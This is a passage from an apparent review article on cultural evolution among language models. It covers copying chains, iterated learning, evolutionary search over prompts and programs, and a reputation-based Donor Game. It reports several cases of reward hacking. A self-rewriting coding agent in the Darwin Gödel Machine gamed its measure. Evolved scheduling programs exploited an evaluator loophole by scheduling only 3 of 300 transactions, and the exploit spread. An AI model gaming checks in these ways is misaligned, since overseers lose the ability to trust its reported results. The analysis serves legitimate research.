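Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but their strengths varied widely. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero, while length had a weaker attractor. The instruction "continue" produced the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest. To check that the freedom to make changes explained this difference, the researchers asked one model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". The attractors grew stronger with the size of the change, except for length. Results also varied between models from the same company, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 making texts shorter on average and its GPT-4o-mini making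 them longer.

The ranking of models after one step can differ from their ranking after many. When the models were told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. An experimenter who compares mutation operators on only one round of rewriting could therefore choose the one with the larger long-run bias.

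### A hostile message becomes a eulogy

One starting text is a furious reply to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. It calls the recipient an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had continued the text for 50 steps, the result was a eulogy for a dear friend, with the line "Rest easy, knowing that you are surrounded by our love and gratitude."

Hostile text became affectionate in this experiment, and so did quite different texts in other chains. There was no selection, since no message had a recipient to please or a rival to beat. The text changed because GPT-3.5 tends to write warm prose when the instruction leaves it room to. If these had been messages between trading agents, and a researcher had saved only the first and last generations, the change could have been mistaken for adaptation. Biologists often treat such convergence as a sign of adaptation,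 and the researcher could reason that friendly messages spread because friendly agents attract more partners.

The results from the other two instructions support this reading. When the instruction was to take inspiration from the message, the chain ended with general advice about authentic relationships. When it was to rephrase the message, the chain ended with a calmer letter that still breaks off the friendship, citing the other person's arrogance and insincerity. The warmth therefore depended on the wording of the copying instruction, whereas an adaptation would depend on what recipients reward.

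A chain cannot show whether friendly messages would be copied more than others if messages competed. Angry posts might attract more readers and be copied more often than eulogies.

### Copying in networks

In a chain, each new text is based on one earlier text. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) based each new text on several in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, an earlier study led by the same group at the French research institute Inria. Ten agents each wrote a story, and in every later generation each agent received its neighbours' latest stories and wrote a new one. Over ten generations, the stories became more alike and less like those of the first generation. This happened fastest when every agent was linked to every other, more slowly when the agents formed two close-knit groups, and slowest when they formed a circle.

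When a single variant takes over a flask of bacteria, its lineage has outgrown or outlasted the others. In the networks, no agent was replaced, but the stories still blended because agents with the same neighbours read the same material. Loss of diversity is therefore not evidence of selection when new agents read texts from many parents.

The instructions mattered here too. Agents told to repeat what they received stayed close to the original stories, and agents told to be as different as possible did not converge. When half the agents were told to be creative and half to be uncreative, the population behaved more like an all-creative one than like an average of all-creative and all-uncreative ones. The researchers call these results preliminary, with five runs per condition. Their similarity score compares the words in two stories, so it would miss a plot retold in different words.

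### A hundred steps with a newer model

The models in these studies are now several generations old. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each starting text. It instructed the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent.

In one experiment, ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from tentative speculation to "mathematical fact". They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, and all ended near 4.4, with the range shrinking by 87.5%. Texts that began assertively still ended slightly higher on average (4.54) than those that began with hedges (4.29). Convergence on a model's preferred style therefore occurs in a newer model as well as in early chatbots, but one newer model is not enough to tell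 whether the tendency has grown stronger or weaker.

Another experiment began with a 195-word news story about the renovation of three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details, of which an average of 8.8 remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain, but hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step. The final texts were about 50 words long, probably partly because the instruction was to pass on the important parts.

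Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this as "selective survival". Whether the phrase is apt depends on what counts as an individual. If each detail is an individual, there was selection among details, because the city's name kept being copied and the hedges were lost. If the individual is the whole text, as in most experiments with evolving prompts, every text left one copy and the lost details are a copying bias. Human readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals, although they recalled fewer facts from them. Persuasiveness had no effect on which texts the program passed on, so these ratings are not evidence that the texts evolved to persuade.

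These measurements concern how a text reads, but an evolving agent also needs its text to work. A trading strategy, for example, could keep its tone through fifty rewrites and still lose the rule that made it profitable. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that earlier chain studies did not check how well knowledge of a task with known rules survives copying.

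A chain does not have to settle on a single text. In one of the program-rewriting chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. They also compared seven models and found that recent ones differ widely in how many program structures they produce in a chain. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225.

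### Why chains drift towards what the model expects

The theory of iterated learning offers an explanation for attractors. Each learner in a chain infers a rule from the previous learner's examples and then produces examples for the next. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if the learners are Bayesian, meaning they weigh the examples against their prior beliefs, then in the long run the chain reflects those beliefs and no longer depends on the examples that started it.

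Suppose there are two rules, A and B. Every learner starts 70% confident in A, which is odds of 7 to 3, and sees one example, which points to the previous learner's rule two times in three. An example pointing to A raises the odds on A to 14 to 3, or 82%, and an example pointing to B lowers them to 7 to 6, or 54%. A learner who always adopts the more probable rule will therefore adopt A whatever it sees, so B disappears in one step. If learners instead adopt each rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it, the chance that a learner adopts A approaches 70% along the chain, even if the first learner taught B.

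*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the theory in reverse, running chains to infer a model's expectations. In linguistics, *Neutral evolution* (2011) uses a related result to support making change without selection the null model against which claims of selection are tested.

Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, prove that if each learner adopts the most probable rule, a long enough chain settles on a single rule that the prior favours. They tested this with four language models, including GPT-4. Each model saw examples of which objects turned on a light, guessed the rule, and wrote new examples for the next generation. As predicted, the models' probabilities concentrated on a few rules and eventually almost entirely on one. The researchers then introduced a bias by naming one object "screen"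 and adding an irrelevant request to turn off the screen after the experiment. The chains drifted towards rules in which the screen did not turn on the light, more readily when the examples gave weaker evidence against the bias.

In another version of the experiment, a program tested the model's rule against the eight original examples in each generation, and the model then revised the rule. The researchers had chosen examples that fitted at least two rules, one with the planted bias and one without. With one version of GPT-3.5, adding this check raised the average number of examples the final rule accounted for from 5.6 to 7.4. It also raised the share of runs that ended with the planted bias from 80% to 100%. The check removed rules that didn't fit the examples, and the model's bias determined which of the remaining rules it chose. When several strategies in an evolving population score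 equally well, the survivors may likewise reflect the model's bias.

### Chains of retrained models

Models can also copy earlier models by training on their output. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, had two older models write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings took similar forms. When they started from ordinary text, the score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started from artificially regular text, it peaked at 0.54 and fell to nearly the same level, 0.33.

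Guo and colleagues also tried keeping only 70% of the passages, chosen either at random or by their scores on comprehension tests. Only the comprehension filter kept the score from declining. The random filter served as a neutral control, showing that discarding text was not enough to prevent the decline.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, report results that seem to contradict the idea that chains amplify bias. They trained a model to show a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then used its output to train a fresh copy of the original model, and repeated the cycle. The trait usually stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In one set of chat experiments where it did grow, increasing the number of initial examples from 24 to 26 made it fade instead.

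The results may differ because Ren and colleagues' theory predicts the growth of tendencies that the original model already favours, whereas Roe and colleagues planted traits from outside. When a planted trait fades, the chain is returning to the original model's habits. When it persists, as it did in chains with hundreds of examples per generation, there may be enough examples to outweigh those habits. Traits did grow reliably under a different procedure, in which each model continued from the previous model's training and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. That procedure does not isolate copying, because it favours some answers over others in every cycle.

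## Evolving prompts and programs towards a set score

A copying chain becomes a search when a program scores every new text and the model keeps rewriting only those that score well. Engineers have used this method since 2023 to improve prompts and computer code. It is a clear case of the breeder scenario, since people choose the score and their software controls the copying. The engineers usually want one good text, so most of their papers report the best score and give little detail about how the population changed. The experiments still help test the claim that selection moves a population further than random survival would.

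### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolved instructions that help a language model answer questions such as school arithmetic problems. Each member of the population consists of two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting the task-prompts. The model reads the first task-prompt with the question and writes out some reasoning, then reads the second and gives its answer.

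1. To create a member, the program joins a random mutation-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", to a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and a plain description of the problem. Whatever the model writes next becomes a task-prompt. The program continues until it has 50 members.
2. The program measures fitness by giving a member 100 random questions from a training set and counting the correct answers.
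3. It pairs the members at random. The higher scorer in each pair survives, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the loser.
4. The program repeats the scoring and pairing for 20 to 30 generations.

This survival rule is fairly gentle. Every winner leaves two copies, counting itself, and every loser leaves none, so the variance in copies is 1 and the effective population size is about 49. But the scores are noisy. If a prompt answers 80% of all questions correctly, its score on a random hundred questions will typically differ from 80% by about 4 points. If two prompts answer different batches, one that is truly 2 points better wins only about 64% of the time.

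To mutate a winner, the program picks one of nine operators at random. The basic one joins the mutation-prompt *M* to the task-prompt *P* and lets the model write the new version:

*P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*)

One mutation-prompt told the model to "Say that instruction again in another way" and to avoid the original words. Other operators show the model a list of the population's prompts, or the best prompts so far in chronological order, and have it continue the list. Another shows the model a correct solution and has it guess the instruction that led to it. Fernando and colleagues call this operator Lamarckian, because something an agent achieved during its life enters the text its descendants inherit.

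The mutation-prompts evolve as well. One operator rewrites *M* with a fixed instruction *H*, which tells the model to summarize and improve it:

*M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*)

The program immediately uses *M*′ to rewrite the task-prompt. Survival depends only on the task-prompts' scores, so a mutation-prompt spreads by being passed on with winning task-prompts. Part of the mutation bias in Promptbreeder is therefore heritable and subject to selection, whereas in the copying chains the experimenter fixed the bias by choosing a model and an instruction.

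Google's PaLM 2-L model correctly answered 83.9% of questions on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when given the best evolved prompt. It reached 60.5% with an improved version of Plan-and-Solve, a well-known hand-written strategy. The best evolved prompt was just the word "SOLUTION", which suggests that reading an inherited text does not always show why it works.

Fernando and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, in populations of ten. Most removals lowered fitness, and the varied wording of the starting prompts mattered most. In a test on recognizing hate speech, where the problem description was only "Solve the Problem", accuracy fell from 81.6% to 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator. But the removals changed only how the model writes new prompts. None replaced the survival rule with random survival, so they do not measure how much selection contributed.

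### From rewording to diagnosis

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a simpler system from the same month, kept the rewriting instructions fixed and started from a mixture of human-written and model-written prompts. In one version, the program picks two parent prompts and has the model combine them and mutate the result. A prompt with score *s*ᵢ becomes a parent with probability *s*ᵢ / Σ*s*ⱼ, its share of the population's total score. Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, the program keeps the better half of the combined set.

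Most of the selection in this design comes from that cut. The choice of parents is nearly random when scores are close, because a prompt that scores 75% becomes a parent only about 7% more often than one that scores 70%. On seven language-understanding tasks with the small model Alpaca-7B, the evolved prompts averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for human-written prompts and 73.8% for APE, an earlier method that relies mainly on sampling many prompts. A second version of EvoPrompt, which mutates only the parts where two prompts differ, reached 77.1%.

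More recent systems give the rewriting model much more information. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) saves the full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and any comments from the evaluator, such as an error message from a failed program. A model reads this record, works out what went wrong, and revises the prompt. GEPA keeps the revision only if it scores higher than its parent on the same small batch of problems.

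GEPA also has an unusual rule for choosing parents. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves only problems 1 and 2. GEPA discards C, because A solves every problem C does and one more. It keeps B despite its low average, because no other prompt solves problem 4. It then picks A three times in four and B one time in four, in proportion to the number of problems on which each is best. A greedy rule would always rewrite A, which has the highest average.

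Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule with everything else held fixed, using the model Qwen3 8B on four tasks. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1. The choice of survivors made a difference, and the strictest selection was not the most effective. Every rule in the comparison used the scores, so the experiment has no equivalent of a neutral control.

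The evolved prompts also improved the scores of a model that was not used to evolve them. Prompts evolved entirely with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini over six tasks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Much of the improvement must therefore come from text that helps both models, although some of it is specific to one model.

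Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score, searching for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction on how to format the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The search method was the same, so its usual tendency to produce helpful prompts must depend heavily on the score.

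### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, the inherited text is a computer program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such systems share. A database stores programs and their scores. The system picks one or more high-scoring programs, puts them in a prompt, and has the model write a new one. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the system adds the program and its score to the database.

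In bin packing, one of FunSearch's test problems, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The evolving program scores every bin with enough room, and the item goes into the highest-scoring bin. The evaluator runs each program on many sequences of items and compares the number of bins it uses with a theoretical minimum. A common hand-written rule, Best Fit, chooses the bin that will have the least space left. On 20 standard sequences, Best Fit uses 5.8% more bins than the minimum, and the rule FunSearch discovered uses 5.3% more.

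If the model rewrote only the best program, the database would soon fill with near-copies of it. FunSearch therefore divides the database into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. OpenEvolve, a public program that follows AlphaEvolve's approach, also uses islands and periodically copies good programs between them. Within each island, it sorts programs into a grid by features such as length, and a new program has to beat only the program already in its cell. A short program with a mediocre score can thus survive alongside a long one with a better score, and may later lead to a program better than either.

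AlphaEvolve tested the value of evolution by having the model start from the same initial program every time. This version did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on a problem about packing spheres. Such tests usually allow both versions the same number of programs, but the comparison is still unequal.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), the evolving program is itself an agent. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI started with one coding agent and had it study records of its failures and rewrite its own code. They scored each new version on programming tasks and archived every version that could still edit code. Any archived version could become a parent. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the score rose from 20% to 50% while the base model stayed fixed. Because each agent writes its own offspring, a change in its code can affect both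 how well it performs and how it mutates. One variant raised its score by gaming the measure instead of fixing the problem the measure was meant to detect.

### Rules for a small society

An inherited text can also govern a whole group. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) evolve a "constitution", a list of rules in order of priority, which six agents all follow. The agents share a 6 × 6 grid and are split into two teams, each of which has to collect materials for a building project. On each of 40 turns, an agent can do one thing, such as move, gather or deposit materials, send a message, attack or steal. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited least.

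The score for a constitution is

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*

where *P* is the completed share of the two projects, *V* is the share of agents alive at the end, and *C* measures attacks and thefts on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative result counts as zero. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so *V* cannot exceed one third and the maximum score is 0.6. If the agents don't kill one another, differences in the score depend entirely on how much they build and how often they fight.

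The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents and hoard materials, which scored zero. The search ran for 30 iterations on three islands, using two simulations to score each new constitution. The best constitution averaged 0.556 over ten simulations. One that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.332, and a short set of rules about being helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249.

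The first rule of the evolved constitution requires agents to deposit any material their team needs immediately. It also discourages most messages. Social actions, mainly messages, made up 0.9% of agents' actions under the evolved constitution, compared with 54.7% under Claude's constitution and 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents following the same precise rules could predict one another's behaviour, while agents with vague rules spent turns announcing their plans.

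The comparison with Claude does not isolate the effect of selection. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude as knowing the objective, but the prompt they reproduce explains the game without giving the scoring formula. Claude also had only one attempt and no feedback. The model that rewrote the constitutions received their scores, with separate figures for productivity and conflict, and its instructions included the question "Are agents wasting turns?" The difference between 0.556 and 0.332 therefore combines the effects of selection, repeated attempts, feedback and a useful hint.

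The ten simulations also do not show that evolution would reach the same result again, because they all test one constitution. Kumar and colleagues ran the evolution itself five times. The two runs with three islands reached best scores of 0.577 and 0.530, and the three with one island reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255. Agents spent 65% of their actions on social behaviour in the worst run and 17% in the single-island run that reached 0.536, so agents did not have to be nearly silent to achieve a high score.

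The agents compete to survive, but this competition does not affect what the next generation inherits. Each new simulation starts with six agents that share the same constitution, regardless of which agents the Overseer removed before. Selection acts on the constitutions, each scored on the performance of the whole group, with a penalty for conflict. This score rewards peaceful rules, so the experiment does not test whether selfish agents would displace helpful ones.

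### A mutation operator that runs experiments

Peng and colleagues tested how much the search improves when the model can investigate a program before submitting it. In their system, AgenticEvolve, an agent runs each island and keeps a continuous record of its work. It edits a program, submits it for scoring, and sees which programs have done best. Before each submission, it can also write and run up to ten experiments. The comparison version was identical except that the agent couldn't run experiments.

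Each version ran five times with each of three base models. For bin packing, the table gives the average percentage by which the final programs exceeded the theoretical minimum number of bins on sequences the agents had not seen.

| Base model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
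| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |

The version with experiments also did better with all three models at scheduling jobs in a simulated factory, although the difference was not statistically significant with GLM. Each run with experiments cost several times as much, for example $3.69 instead of $0.34 for bin packing with Qwen, so Peng and colleagues also compared the versions at equal cost. The advantage remained for bin packing, but in scheduling the version without experiments was ahead at first because its early improvements were cheap.

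They also had both versions find the equations behind twelve datasets. The version with experiments recovered eleven of the equations, allowing for negligible extra terms, and the version without recovered six. On this task, the version with experiments cost less, at $6.54 in total compared with $12.12. Each version ran only once per equation, so these counts are less certain than the bin-packing results.

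One of the bin-packing runs shows how the experiments help. Before its first submission, an agent using GLM generated 400 sequences of items and studied how Best Fit wasted space. It found that gaps too small for any item accounted for 58% of the waste. It then designed a rule that estimates how much space a bin will eventually waste, and tuned it on its own sequences. The rule reduced the excess on the hidden sequences from 6.6% to 5.4% in a single step.

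No candidates had competed at that point. In the Price equation, this improvement counts as transmission, because the copy was better than its parent. Similarly, two of the three islands recovered one of the equations exactly in their first submission. In such a system, a capable mutation operator can contribute as much to a rising score as selection does.

### The same budget without evolution

A score can determine which text to return at the end, which texts become parents, or both. Independent sampling uses it only to choose the text to return. The model writes many programs from scratch, and the researcher keeps the best. If the scores of these programs follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. These gains require no heredity, but they become very slow as the number of samples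 grows. Evolution should do better than independent sampling when a good program is a useful starting point for a better one.

A fair comparison of the two has to give them the same resources. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured resources in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They analysed 600 evolutionary runs with GPT-5 mini, covering five tasks and three search systems. Generating an evolved program took about six times as many tokens as generating an independent one, mainly because the prompt for an evolved program includes earlier programs. A comparison that allows each side 1,000 programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

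With equal numbers of tokens, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. The problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that on this task a good program can be improved in many ways, while on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good as improving an existing program. Their comparison covers only the early part of the evolutionary runs, when scores were still rising, so they regard the margins as lower bounds.

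*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, with two simpler methods. The first samples programs independently. In the second, the model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random subset of those that ran without errors before writing the next batch. This second method comes close to a neutral control, because programs have descendants but a high score does not help a program become a parent.

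Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. The method with random parents matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of them, and independent sampling did so on four. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may account for some of these results. On ten programming problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

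The method with random parents matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a smaller budget. But it did much worse at finding how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the simple methods reached 438.

Gideoni and colleagues found that people's choices often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve matched an earlier record in all three runs when its prompt was full of expert hints about packing circles in a square, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On another problem, all methods improved a known mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all methods reached 0.3482.

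Evolution has done clearly better in other comparisons. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. It measured improvement on a scale where 0% is a simple baseline and 100% is a reference program that can see the true state of the network. On new data, the best independently written programs averaged 16.3%, evolution from scratch 32.1%, and evolution from an existing program 51.0%. Each method produced the same number of programs but may have used different numbers of tokens. The evolved programs also benefited from feedback about their parents' performance, which the independent programs did not have.

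In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ways to train a small language model faster. Search that built on earlier results overtook independent sampling after the first batch of 80 ideas and stayed ahead up to 240. However, the ranking can depend on when the comparison stops. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found a task on which the search system that looked worst with one run was the best with forty.

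Records of the runs help explain why evolution often adds so little. According to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), about 30% of the lines that models added to programs were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. The best program usually had only a few ancestors, so most of the budget went on branches that contributed nothing to it. On mathematical tasks, ordinary numerical tuning of a single intermediate program often did as well as the rest of the run.

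A search can also select candidates that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues had several methods design procedures for solving competition problems, choosing the best design by its score on a small set of questions. The chosen designs lost more than 10 percentage points on new questions, and a simple majority vote among several answers did better. The new questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about 5 points on them. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) describes a similar problem on a small scale. Even a random walk through possible prompts found some that scored better during development, but these gains did not always carry over to new examples.

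The comparisons suggest that the choice of parents accounts for much of the gain on some tasks and almost none on others. The rest comes from the number of attempts, the feedback to the model, and how people set up the problem.

### When the evaluator has a loophole

Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs and found a failure in a task that involved scheduling 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent ones, but only by scheduling just 3 of the transactions. The evaluator hadn't checked that a program scheduled them all. When the researchers counted only complete schedules, evolution's advantage with that search system fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

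The exploit also spread through the population. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. As Müller and his co-authors would expect, variants that passed an imperfect check without doing the task had spread faster than variants that did it. Nobody had to intend this result or write it into the survival rule, because the rule copied high scorers and the easiest way to score highly was to leave out most of the work.

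The researchers found no such exploits on the two geometry tasks, where the evaluator verified every solution. Better checking can therefore remove this kind of selection, at least where a program can fully test an answer. Counting the transactions was enough to reveal the cheating in the scheduling task, but no equally simple count exists for qualities such as honesty or good advice.

### Breeding in a deployed product

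Companies already use this kind of selection. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system that evolves the prompts of customer-support agents, because a round of manual improvement could take weeks. Software combines and mutates the prompts, scores them on chosen measures, and keeps the best. Prompts that break business rules receive zero fitness or are removed before selection. These safeguards work only when the software can detect a violation, which is the same weakness that the scheduling programs exploited.

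The evidence from prompts, programs and constitutions supports some confidence that when people set a score and copy the texts that do well on it, selection among variants written by a language model reliably raises the score. The gains are often smaller than the headline comparisons suggest. Because people choose the goal, as breeders do, these results are weak evidence about what would spread if nobody had chosen one.

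The candidates also rarely interact. A bin-packing program's score does not depend on the other programs in the database, and each constitution is tested separately. The parasites in Tierra could evolve only because they could run their neighbours' code. A program that works alone has no neighbour to exploit or help, so these experiments cannot show whether selection favours selfish agents over cooperative ones. Testing that requires an agent's success to depend on how other agents behave.

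## The Donor Game over ten generations

In the Donor Game, each gift reduces the giver's wealth but increases the group's total. Vallinder and Hughes had populations of language model agents play it for ten generations. Only the richer half survived each generation. Because an agent's success depends on how the others treat it, the game can test whether selfish variants displace helpful ones when helping makes the helper poorer. Giving rose over the generations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

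### Help that someone else repays

In direct reciprocity, two people who meet often can repay each other's help. In indirect reciprocity, a third person gives the reward: A helps B, C learns of it, and C later helps A. Indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among strangers, but only if news of past behaviour spreads, so that people have reputations.

In 1998 the theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled reputation as an "image score" that rises when a player helps and falls when it refuses. Suppose help costs the donor *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, and the donor knows the recipient's score with probability *q*. Players who help only those with a good enough score can hold out against free riders, who take and never give, if

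*qb* > *c*

When help is worth twice what it costs, donors need to know the score more than half the time.

The rule is vulnerable to players who help everyone, regardless of score. While there are no free riders, these players do just as well as the discriminating ones, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, free riders can prosper again. Under more robust rules, refusing someone with a bad reputation counts as justified punishment and does not harm the refuser's own reputation. When reputations are simply good or bad, theorists have found eight rules that keep cooperation stable, and all include justified punishment.

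### The rules

A generation has 12 agents, all running on the same base model, and proceeds as follows.

1. Each new agent writes a one-sentence strategy. In the first generation it has only a description of the game to go on.
2. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the program forms six pairs, each with a donor and a recipient. The donor gives away as much as it likes, and the recipient gets double. Donors become recipients in the next round, and recipients become donors.
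3. The agents play the whole game a second time from scratch with the final roles reversed, because whoever receives in the last round tends to finish richer.
4. The six agents with the highest average holdings survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of their own.

From the second round on, a donor sees what share of its holdings the recipient gave away in the previous round, and to whom. From the third round it also sees what that earlier partner gave in the round before that, and from the fourth it sees one round further back. This chain is the least information that allows justified punishment. If the recipient gave only 5% last time, the donor can check whether the partner who received that 5% had been stingy too.

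Under these rules, an agent can gain from being generous if its partners respond to its reputation. Suppose an agent with 50 units gives 60% instead of 40%, which is 10 more units. In the next round, its partner has 100 units and gives the same percentage the agent gave, so it gives 60 units instead of 40. Because donations are doubled, the agent receives 40 more units and gains 30 overall. If its partner had ignored reputation, the agent would have lost the 10 units.

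Agents must face some partners more than once, although Vallinder and Hughes write that they never do. The six agents that give in the first round give in every odd round, always to the other six, so each agent has only six possible partners over 12 rounds. At best, the program can make sure that nobody gives to the same agent twice, which does not exclude direct reciprocity. Direct reciprocity probably played little part, though, because the prompt does not show a donor who has given to it, except where the chain happens to include that gift.

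### The maximum of 30,720 units

If every donor always gives everything, a pair that starts with 20 units has 30 after the first round: the donor has nothing, and the recipient has its own 10 plus twice the donor's 10. From then on, every donor holds all of the money in its pair and every recipient holds none, so each of the remaining 11 rounds doubles the total. The final average per agent is

(30 / 2) × 2¹¹ = 15 × 2,048 = 30,720

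Wealth grows so fast that differences in wealth exaggerate differences in generosity. The table shows the average wealth agents would reach if they all gave the same share in every round.

| Share given | Average after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

In the short version of Vallinder and Hughes's study, presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS 2025, the charts of individual runs go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. If every agent gives the same share of its resources, those amounts correspond to shares of about 80%, 55% and 20%. A fourfold difference in giving can therefore produce a 150-fold difference in wealth.

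### Rising, wavering and falling

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. All five GPT-4o populations ended up with fewer resources over the generations, though they had few to begin with. Several Gemini populations improved for a few generations and then collapsed. The average across the Claude runs rose strongly, but the increase came from only three of the five.

The strategies changed in the same directions. One first-generation Claude agent opened with a gift of 40%, and one from the tenth generation opened with 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o agents opened with 20% and 6%. In their strategies, Gemini agents mostly described the donation as "moderate" without giving a figure.

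The strategies also grew longer, especially Claude's. By the tenth generation, some contained weighted averages, upper and lower limits, bonuses and random adjustments. This complexity is poor evidence of adaptation, because some of it could never have any effect. For example, one Claude strategy included a change after round 15, but the game lasts 12 rounds, which the agents do not know. The strategies may have grown longer simply because a model that is repeatedly asked to modify advice keeps adding to it.

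### Does the first generation decide the outcome?

In the three Claude runs that became cooperative, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation. In the two that did not, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population will end in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

A small difference in the wording of the first strategies could greatly change how much agents give when every agent bases its donations on those of others. Two of the first-generation Claude strategies start with a donation of 40%. Under one, the agent then donates the average of the donations it can see. If every agent followed this strategy exactly, donations would stay at 40% throughout the game. Under the other, the agent donates that average plus 10 percentage points, and a population of such agents would reach 99% by the twelfth round.

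The evidence for a threshold is still thin. If first-generation giving were unrelated to the outcome, the three successful populations would still be the three most generous of the five one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes also published results from ten more Claude runs with the same settings but did not report their first-generation donations, which would have been an obvious check. Even a reliable correlation would not show that early giving causes later success, because whatever made a population generous at the start might also keep making its newcomers generous. An experimenter could test this by writing founding strategies with initial donations of, say, 40%, 50% or 60% and assigning them to runs at random.

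### What changes when the game changes

When Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of doubling them, giving still rose with Claude, changed little with Gemini and fell with GPT-4o. When they showed donors only the recipient's last gift, and not the rest of the chain, giving rose less with Claude, and the gains in some Gemini runs disappeared.

That second result suggests that agents used the information needed for justified punishment. But a donor with a longer chain also sees more of what is normal in the population, so agents may have been copying the typical donation. The shortest chain in the study had one step, so there was no run in which donors saw nothing about the recipient. Such a run would show how much of the giving depends on reputation.

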